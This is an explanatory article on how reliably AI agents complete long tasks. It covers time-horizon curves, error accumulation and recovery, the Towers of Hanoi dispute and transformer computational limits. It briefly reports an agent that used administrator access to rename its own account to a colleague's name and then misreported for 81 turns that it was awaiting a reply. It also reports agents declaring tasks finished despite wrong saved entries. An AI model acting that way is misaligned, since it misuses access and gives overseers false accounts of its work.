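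These refits can also be used to estimate κ, because on a Weibull curve the 80% horizon is 0.322^(1/κ) times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about 68 minutes and the 50% horizon about 11 hours, which gives a κ of about 0.5. METR also estimated what the horizons would be with exact human times, by adding more noise to the times and extrapolating back to zero noise. The corrected horizons, 1 hour 14 minutes and 6 hours 49 minutes, give a κ of about 0.66. Some of the apparent fall in hazard may therefore come from imprecise task lengths, although METR considers the correction very uncertain.

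### What a 27-hour horizon means for reliable work

By November 2026, the 50% horizons of public models reached up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Someone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time needs a different number, and it depends heavily on the choice of curve. On a Weibull curve, the horizon at success rate p is

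t_p = T × (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/κ)

For a success rate of 99%, the fraction in brackets is 0.0145, or 1/69. With a constant hazard, κ is 1, and the 99% horizon is 27 hours × 0.0145, or about 23 minutes. With κ at 0.6, the fraction is raised to the power 1.67, which gives 0.00086 and a 99% horizon of about 84 seconds.

The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 27-hour horizon. The log-logistic column uses a β of 0.73 so that its 80% horizon matches the Weibull curve's.

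| | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% horizon | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes | 81 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 84 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% horizon | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Success at 108 hours | 6% | 20% | 27% |
| Success at 270 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 16% |

An agent whose hazard falls during a task succeeds less often on tasks shorter than its 50% horizon, and more often on longer ones, than an agent with a constant hazard and the same horizon. This makes it less suitable for small, unsupervised jobs that must not go wrong, but more useful for very large jobs when someone can make several attempts and check the results.

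Requiring high reliability also shortens the horizon more than a constant hazard suggests. Under a constant hazard, the 99.9% horizon is about 1/690 of the 50% horizon. (Some copies of Ord's 2025 paper misprint this as 1/70, which is the ratio for 99%.) Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten if the hazard is constant, but by about 46 if κ is 0.6.

The smallest numbers in the table are not very reliable. They combine a κ of 0.6, which comes from models no later than Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's earlier tasks, with a 27-hour figure from newer models on new, harder tasks. If κ is 0.5, as the refit for Opus 4.6 suggests, the 99% horizon drops to 20 seconds, and if κ is 0.9, it rises to 15 minutes.

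The Weibull and log-logistic curves can also differ much more than they do in the table, where they share an 80% horizon. In an example Ord gives from Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic curve's. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve as more plausible in advance, but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

A few failures on very short tasks can substantially change an agent's measured horizon, and removing them can lower it. METR took the results of Opus 4.6 and replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks.

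METR's shortest tasks allow a rough check on predictions of high success rates. In tests by Kwa and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus, which has a 50% horizon of 6.4 minutes, succeeded on 98% of tasks under a minute. For a five-second task, a constant hazard predicts 99.1% for this model and a Weibull curve with κ at 0.6 predicts 95.0%. The observed 98% falls between the two. It may be weak evidence about longer work, since a multiple-choice question that takes five seconds has little in common with the first five seconds of a day-long project.

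### From the shape of the curve to its cause

All three curves use only whether each run passed, not when it failed. Their hazard is estimated by comparing short tasks with different, longer ones, so a falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that the risk of failure falls during any single run.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same pattern even when the hazard on each task is constant. For example, if half the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, the agent completes 73% of the one-hour tasks, so the first hour appears to carry a 27% risk of failure. It completes 35.6% of the eight-hour tasks and 34.0% of the nine-hour ones, so the ninth hour appears to carry a risk of only 4.5%. The average hazard falls because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group.

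Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that every Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, and every log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. A log-logistic curve has β of 1 or less exactly when its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of almost exactly a quarter. For Opus 4.6, the horizons are about 70 minutes and 12 hours, a ratio of about a tenth.

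The hazard within each task could even be rising. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty and all tasks share a within-task shape k. The fitted κ or β only sets a minimum for k, so a κ of 0.6 is compatible with a k of 0.6, 1 or 2. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and widely varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton found for leading models. A κ below 1 for every model is therefore good evidence against a single constant hazard across all tasks, but not evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

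The human figure of 0.37 has the same weakness, since it mixes people of different skill as well as tasks of different difficulty. It was also affected by how METR paid people. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours for people paid to work for up to eight hours. They consider this artificially low, partly because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on. The difference between 0.37 and 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that people are better at recovering from their mistakes.

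*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the same human results as a baseline to estimate the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as the people were. This avoids holding agents to a fixed success rate that people may not reach either, but the flaws in the human curve also affect the estimate.

Longer tasks also differ from shorter ones in ways other than length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time humans needed, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A flat stretch like this makes a fitted curve shallower,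 which lowers κ.

Long tasks are also harder for reasons other than their length. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks of a minute or more on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a novel situation or a limited resource that the agent cannot replenish. Each additional kind was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted, and longer tasks tended to be messier. In a hazard curve, all of this loss appears as an effect of time.

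The curves also measure task length by how long a person would take, which may not be proportional to the number of steps an agent needs. An agent might face the same risk of failure at every step, yet need only about four times as many steps for a task that takes a person ten times as long. The number of steps would then grow as t^0.6, where t is the human time, and success would follow a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. The hazard per minute of human work would fall as tasks got longer, even though the hazard per agent step stayed constant. A κ below 1 is therefore compatible with LeCun's formula if the formula measures length in agent steps.

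The runs only partly support the idea that one failed subtask makes the whole task fail. Kwa and colleagues note that few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake. They read 32 failed runs by an agent built on o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and attributed half to abandoning the task too early, which included submitting an answer without checking it. They attributed another seven to faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic at a crucial step, which is closer to Ord's original account.

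### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same task indicate that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for a given agent, which a single success curve doesn't show. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of runs by one agent on one task, all the runs passed or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if the time a task takes humans were the only thing that determined an agent's chance of success.

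Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate the shape k within a task. In the model, each task has a difficulty z, and one run at length t succeeds with probability e^(−z(t/s)^k), where s is a fixed unit of time. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, e^(−2z(t/s)^k). Multiplying t by 2^(1/k) also doubles the exponent, so the chance of succeeding twice in a row at length t equals the chance of succeeding once at length 2^(1/k) × t. This remains true after averaging over tasks of different difficulty.

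If the hazard stays constant during each task, an agent is as likely to succeed at both of two one-hour tasks as at one two-hour task. The single task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours if the hazard falls during a task, and shorter if it rises.

If the hazard were constant, requiring four successes in a row instead of one would make the 50% horizon four times shorter. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, in which the horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6. Zhao also describes an analysis by an anonymous group that found values of k above 1. Taken at face value, these results mean that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's curve seemed to show.

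A k above 1 may partly reflect agents that either know how to do a task or don't. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, four successes would be as likely as one, and the formula would give an infinite k even though no risk had built up during any run.

The method also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Pass or fail results at the end of a run are not enough to test this, so Zhao used an artificial task in which a program could check each step. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered the average accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens for the first model.

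## Why the error rate changes during a run

LeCun's formula assumes the same risk of error at every step. In practice, the risk can rise as mistakes accumulate in the context, an effect called self-conditioning. The model can also recover from a mistake before it ruins the task. Researchers have studied both effects by inserting errors into a run and measuring what the model does next.

### A long task that needs no planning

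Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test only *execution*, their term for carrying out a plan that is already given. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter English words. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and writes the new total. The dictionary supplies the knowledge needed for the task, and the sequence of words supplies the plan.

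The experiment compared seven openly available models: Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to answer directly, without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted clearly longer before making a mistake, although the task doesn't require any extra knowledge a larger model might have.

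If the error rate were constant, a 50% success rate at 15 turns would mean about 95.5% accuracy on each turn. The models started out more accurate than that, so their accuracy must have fallen during the run. Sinha and colleagues confirmed the drop by scoring each turn on whether the model added the right number to its previous total, which kept earlier mistakes from counting against later turns.

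Accuracy could fall during a run because the context grows longer or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers of their own and varied the share that were wrong. Any drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 100 with an error-free history is due to length, and any further drop at turn 100 as the share of wrong answers rises is due to the errors.

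Both effects appeared. Making models larger largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history but did worse after a history full of errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is the harmful side of a useful ability. Models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, so they pick up patterns of mistakes in the prompt just as they pick up patterns from good examples.

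Accuracy does not always decline over a large number of turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had Qwen3 models in the same range of sizes write down a counter that rose by one at every step. The models stayed accurate on this task where models had failed on the running total. The paper attributes the difference to the easier work in each step, which was adding one instead of looking up a number and adding two digits.

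### How far reasoning models escape

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Earlier turns may also have had less influence because the software removed their reasoning, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers.

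Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped models without reasoning. Gemma 3 12B, for example, kept going for longer. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs. But an agent debugging a large program may need something it read a hundred steps earlier.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 managed more than six. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the step-horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini's to about one in 540. These are 2025 models, and the test measures one long answer, not a long exchange with tools.

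Later experiments found that earlier mistakes still affect reasoning models somewhat. *Contextual Drag* (2026) placed failed attempts in the context of 11 reasoning models, on eight tasks that included mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The new solutions resembled the faulty reasoning and repeated similar errors. Performance fell even for the most advanced models, though less than for small open ones. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, got worse results when it repeatedly revised its own work.

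The two results may be compatible. In the running-sum task, a model can ignore its old totals and add the numbers again, because all the words are still in the context. A failed solution to a hard problem, however, contains reasoning that the model may repeat.

An earlier mistake can also make a model fail on problems it usually solves. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave models spatial-reasoning problems 50 times each, with and without a mistake in an earlier turn. For GPT-4.1, the rank correlation between scores with and without the mistake was only 0.13, so how often it solved a problem without the mistake barely predicted how often it solved the same problem with it. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

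### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

The distinction between planning and execution is central to a dispute about the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player must move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves: 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

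In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models without tools on this puzzle and three others. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk version almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more disks they solved none. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

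Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the test. A move takes about ten tokens, so an output limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most, and some models stopped early with a note that the answer would otherwise get too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models solved 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen also showed that some of the study's River Crossing puzzles, for which the models had received a zero, had no solution.

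Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. The models typically made their first wrong move long before they ran out of space. This happened around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. Randomness in choosing tokens was not the main cause. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18% of the time with randomness on, but failed with it off. Shojaee and colleagues rejected the use of programs because they wanted to test the model's own reasoning, much as a mathematics exam may forbid software that solves integrals.

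Sinha and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that models fail in carrying out a plan they already know. A model that makes dozens of correct moves before failing evidently knows the plan. This explanation would account for why supplying the method did not help. Their running-sum task supports it, since models failed at that task even though it required no planning.

However, a constant error rate per move does not fit the puzzle data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. At a constant rate, the first mistake would come after about the same number of moves in both puzzles. The larger puzzle somehow made even the early moves harder, much as the models in Zhao's experiment did worse on the first steps of a longer list.

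In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) measured how often models got each individual move wrong. They supplied the strategy and asked for each move in a separate call that contained only the current position, so earlier mistakes could not influence the model. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. On Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places, o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few of them wrong more than half the time once n reached 12. GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort also got some moves wrong more than half the time at n = 15. Different models failed on largely different moves.

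A model that consistently gets one move wrong will almost never finish, however good it is at the others. Asking it again does not help much if it keeps giving the same wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé had the models play several moves ahead from the difficult positions and from the ones just before them, so that the consequences of a bad move could show that it was wrong. On the 195-move puzzle with 13 pieces on each side, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero to 76%.

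In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once the puzzles passed a certain size. They argue that accuracy should decline gradually if a model is genuinely reasoning, and that a sudden collapse indicates that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb.

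For the Towers of Hanoi, this argument is weak because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A solver that got each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. A plot of its success rate against the number of disks would look like a collapse, even though its error rate per move stayed constant.

Models without tools fail at long sequences even when they know the rules. An agent that can run a program can easily solve the Towers of Hanoi, so the puzzle doesn't show a limit on what agents can do. The finding about difficult moves is more relevant to agents, because they may also face a few decisions that they consistently get wrong and that no program can make for them.

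### How recovery changes the arithmetic

So far, an error has either ended the run or made the next one more likely. A simple model shows what happens when an agent can also repair its errors. Suppose that an agent is always either on track or off track. At each step, an agent on track goes wrong with probability e, and an agent off track repairs the damage with probability r. If x_t is the chance of being on track after t steps, then

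x_(t+1) = (1 − e) × x_t + r × (1 − x_t)

The first term covers agents that were on track and stayed there, and the second covers those that returned. The chance stops changing when as many agents leave the track as return to it, so that e × x = r × (1 − x). Solving for x gives

x = r / (e + r)

With an error rate of 1% per step and a repair rate of 20% per step, the agent's chance of being on track settles at 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. The chance starts at 100%, gets close to 95% within about 15 steps, and stays there. Without repair, it would fall to 0.004% after 1,000 steps.

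The result changes if some errors are irreversible. Suppose 2% of errors put the agent permanently off track, for example by deleting the only copy of a file. An agent on track then has a 0.02% chance per step of making such an error. The chance of being on track first drops to about 95%, as before, and then declines towards zero, halving about every 3,600 steps. That is roughly fifty times the half-life without repair, because only one error in fifty is irreversible.

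| Error rate | Repair rate | Share of errors that are irreversible | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | – | 69 |
| 1% | 20% | none | no long-run decline |
| 1% | 20% | 2% | about 3,600 |
| 1% | 40% | 2% | about 3,600 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 2% | about 7,100 |
| 1% | 20% | 1% | about 7,300 |

Over a very long task, the limit depends on how often the agent makes errors that it will never repair. These include errors that would be easy to undo but that nobody notices. Halving the number of errors, or the share that are irreversible, roughly doubles the half-life, while repairing errors twice as fast barely changes it.

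Over many steps, this becomes LeCun's formula with e as the rate of errors that are never repaired, which may be far below the rate of all errors. The two-state model assumes that only the final state matters. An agent that sends a customer a wrong answer and corrects it ten minutes later has recovered in this model, but the customer may already have acted on the wrong answer.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a more detailed model of this kind to records of agent runs, with several intermediate states and two final ones, success and fatal failure. Like the two-state version, it is a *Markov chain*, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. Agent runs may not meet this assumption, so the paper recommends checking the fit before trusting the results. The fit may be poor partly because of self-conditioning, since an agent that is back on track still has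 its old mistakes in the context. If those mistakes cut the repair rate from 20% to 2%, the chance of being on track would settle at 67% instead of 95%.

### Where real runs go wrong

An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking up Alex. It then sent the question to a different colleague and, for the remaining 81 turns, reported that it was waiting for a reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run as an example of an error that was easy to undo but that the agent never noticed.

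One study traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Half of the errors occurred in roughly the first fifth of the run, and they typically became visible only much later. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 41 of these, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Agents tried to respond to problems in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the false belief or faulty state behind the problem, so an agent that got out of a loop often entered a similar one soon afterwards.

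The sample leaves out every run in which recovery led to success, so these numbers do not measure how often agents recover. Claude labelled the runs, and its choice of the faulty step was within one step of an independent human label in 59% of the cases that had both. Another limitation is that the study covers older systems. Still, it suggests why restoring a saved copy of the agent's state is often not enough. Restoring the state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

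Newer models also leave errors unnoticed. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, collected 1,350 runs of a task in which an agent looks up information to fill in a plan, such as a week of meals. Agents declared the task finished in 1,074 runs, but in 393 of those (37%) the plan contained a wrong entry that the agent had made and the software had confirmed as saved.

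Long runs would look much alike, mostly on track with brief lapses, if agents repaired errors at a steady rate, but they would divide into good runs and derailed ones if errors usually persisted. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from 1,000 runs by five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Human experts labelled all 8,509 steps. Once an agent made a mistake, they also marked every later step that depended on it as wrong, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to an unrelated part of the task. The share of wrong steps is therefore a rough measure of how much of a run the agent spent off track.

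| Benchmark | Wrong steps in successful runs | Wrong steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions answered from Wikipedia) | 14% | 65% |
| GAIA (research on the web) | 12% | 63% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 4% | 32% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 8% | 48% |

Successful runs also contained errors, so the agents either recovered from some mistakes or made some that did not matter. Agents spent far more time off track in failed runs. Fan and colleagues attribute this to an accumulation of separate mistakes, but under their labelling rule it could also come from a single mistake that the agent builds on until the end. The runs averaged only 3 to 16 steps, so they are weak evidence about tasks of several hundred steps.

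Programming experiments show more clearly that the repair rate depends on the task. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having them revise faulty programs up to ten times in response to feedback. More than half of the total improvement came from the first revision. Among the programs that never recovered, between 38% and 49% had the same faulty code in all ten attempts. A faulty program was 36 times more likely to recover if another of the model's first attempts at the task had succeeded. The repair rate was high for tasks within the model's reach and close to zero for many others, far from a constant 20%.

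Success rates also drop suddenly in tests that deliberately lengthen a task. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, recorded more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They made tasks longer by inserting necessary subtasks or joining several tasks together. Success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply, at a different length in each setting. In the longest tasks, poor planning and forgotten instructions became the main causes of failure. The researchers interpret the drop as the point where the errors change from ones an agent could repair to ones that derail the whole run. Adding subtasks may also make planning harder, which would produce a drop even if the agent repaired individual errors as well as before.

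A comparison of ten models in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives less uniform results. Qwen3 30B solved 76% of short tasks. At a constant error rate, it would have solved 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22%. But the average across all ten models fell from 76% to 51%, a smaller drop than a constant error rate would produce. The paper suggests that agents tend to persist in an error once they make it. That may well be true of the weaker models, but the averages do not support a general rule that the error rate rises with task length.

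### When correction works

Models are poor at finding their own mistakes without new information. In a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen and colleagues conclude that self-correction without such information does not reliably improve reasoning. Sinha and colleagues tested self-correction on the running sum by telling models to check their previous total every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 improved at first, but checking used so many tokens that its context filled sooner, and it then did worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

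A test suite gives the model information it did not have. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) had ten models extend a growing Python program, ran tests after each addition, and allowed one correction after a failure. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and corrected the largest share of its failures. Some smaller models corrected failures well but did not get especially far. Avoiding errors and repairing them (e and r in the two-state model) therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

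Feedback that identifies what is wrong is much more useful than feedback that only signals an error. In *Contextual Drag*, models generally kept repeating the faulty reasoning from an earlier attempt even when that attempt was labelled incorrect. Pakhomov and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which agents corrected 36% of errors with no hint, 46% with an empty hint and 79% with a correct one.

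Pakhomov and colleagues tested whether the way an agent learns of an error also matters. They took 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong entry in the plan, stopped them two-thirds of the way through the task, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. Across versions of the experiment, they kept the plan the same and changed only the record of earlier actions. They measured recovery as the share of the next few unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, that the new model got right.

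In one version, a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value. Recovery was 66%, compared with 51% after a note of the same length with no useful content. In another version, the record was edited so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value in the first place. The new model could see the right answer in this version too, but recovery was only 44%, compared with 50% when the record was left unchanged, probably because the model treated the entry as finished and did not go back to it. The two versions also differ in other ways, such as who appears to be speaking, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of whether the record is truthful.

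This is consistent with the running-sum experiment, in which correcting the history improved accuracy. The total existed only in the history, so correcting the history also corrected the total. An agent's mistakes also exist outside its context, in files, databases and sent messages, and deleting the record of a mistake leaves its effects in place.

A second experiment, on simulated everyday apps, supports this explanation. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped each run after the agent had changed a database, then independently varied whether the change was there and whether the record showed success or failure. When the change was missing, the completion rate of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 was 28% with a false report of success and 45% with a true report of failure. When the change was present, the rate was 49% with a true report of success and 38% with a false report of failure. The experiment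 covered eight models from four companies. In six of the eight models, the benefit of a success report clearly depended on whether the change was there. The result for the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, was inconclusive.

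## What a transformer can and cannot compute

Mathematical proofs show that training cannot remove some limits on language models. Most of these proofs cover a single run of the network without written reasoning or tools, so many of the limits don't apply to agents.

### One pass through the network

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises these lists in a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once. It uses a mechanism called *attention* to combine what the previous layer computed for different tokens, but only later layers can use the result. A longer input therefore gives each layer more to do in parallel, while the longest chain of operations that depend on one another stays the same length.

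Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The circuits may use threshold gates, which read any number of bits and output 1 if at least a given number of them are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any *log-precision* transformer, which stores each internal value in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. A value of that size can identify any position in the input but cannot store the whole input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone uses.

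If TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, as researchers widely believe, then a transformer cannot solve every system of linear equations in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that this limit applies only to sufficiently large inputs, so a transformer may solve small systems easily. Their proof also does not cover a model that reads its own output, as a language model does whenever it writes more than one token.

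For example, suppose five cups stand in a row, each instruction in a long list rearranges them, and the task is to say where they end up. One can follow the instructions in order, or combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. The second method needs 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million, so a long enough list needs more rounds than any fixed number of layers allows. Counting how often each instruction occurs does not help, because the order matters. Adding a list of numbers is easier, since the order makes no difference and a circuit of fixed depth can do it.

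Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in the class NC¹, which contains TC⁰ and which researchers believe is larger. If NC¹ is larger, no transformer can solve the cup problem at every length in one pass. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on it. Without written steps, the models mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. They could solve the task when they wrote down each intermediate arrangement. Models that received the intermediate arrangements as training targets but could not write them down did not solve the task well, so the benefit of writing came from more than the extra training information.

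*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one pass can get on a version of the task with 60 possible arrangements. Models with two layers followed about the first 8 instructions, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. Doubling the number of layers extended the reach nearly fourfold each time. Large models have many more layers (Gemma 3 27B has 62), so their limit may be well beyond the length of many everyday tasks.

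### How written steps add power

When a model writes a token and reads it back, the information in that token passes through all the layers again. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much computational power this adds for an input of n tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
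| In proportion to log n | Little or nothing more |
| In proportion to n | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the input once, such as the cup problem |
| In proportion to n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues show why a logarithmic number of steps adds so little. Ten written bits can take only 1,024 values, so a wide circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one. Each extra bit doubles the number of values, so this shortcut soon becomes impossible.

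They also prove that a transformer that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. Each token records the output of one gate. To write the next token, the model uses attention to look up the earlier values that the next gate needs, then combines them. For the circuit "x₂ and not x₁", the model first writes the value of "not x₁", then reads that value together with x₂ and writes the answer.

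The content of the written steps matters, because meaningless tokens let the model do more computation in parallel but not in sequence. When He et al. replaced Qwen3-32B's written reasoning with filler and then made it answer, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, fell by 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning had little effect, since the model could still find the one that stated the answer.

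These theorems prove that suitable networks exist under idealised conditions. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the codes that mark each token's position also contain the circuit's wiring, so every input length needs its own network. Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths, but with simplified attention and a slightly altered design. They also expect that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would often require too much computation. For an input of n = 10,000 tokens, a procedure that takes n³ steps would require writing a trillion tokens.

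### What memory and programs add

The theorems on written reasoning assume that the context can grow with every token, but a real model has a limited context window. The scaffold can use files to store intermediate results that do not fit, and return only the part the model needs for the next step. Earlier proofs that transformers can simulate a general-purpose computer, such as one by Schuurmans in 2023, relied on this kind of external memory. Each call to the model still does a bounded amount of sequential work, but the number of calls and the size of the memory can grow with the task.

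A code interpreter can take over most of the sequential work. A program that follows shuffling instructions is a few lines long, whether the list has ten entries or ten million. If the model writes those lines correctly, the processor carries out the steps with almost no errors. The agent still can't solve problems that no program can solve, or problems that would take any computer too long.

### Can a model do or check a task harder than its own computation?

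Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue for a much broader limit. For an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a transformer performs about N² × d operations, regardless of the task. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt. Sikka and Sikka reason that if a task needs more operations than the model performs, the model can get it right only by luck.

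Sikka and Sikka's theorem concerns a prompt of length N that contains a task of smaller size n and complexity n³ or higher. They state that on such a task "an LLM, or an LLM-based agent, will unavoidably hallucinate". The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which establishes that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. They add that a second agent cannot check the first one's answer, because checking would also take too long.

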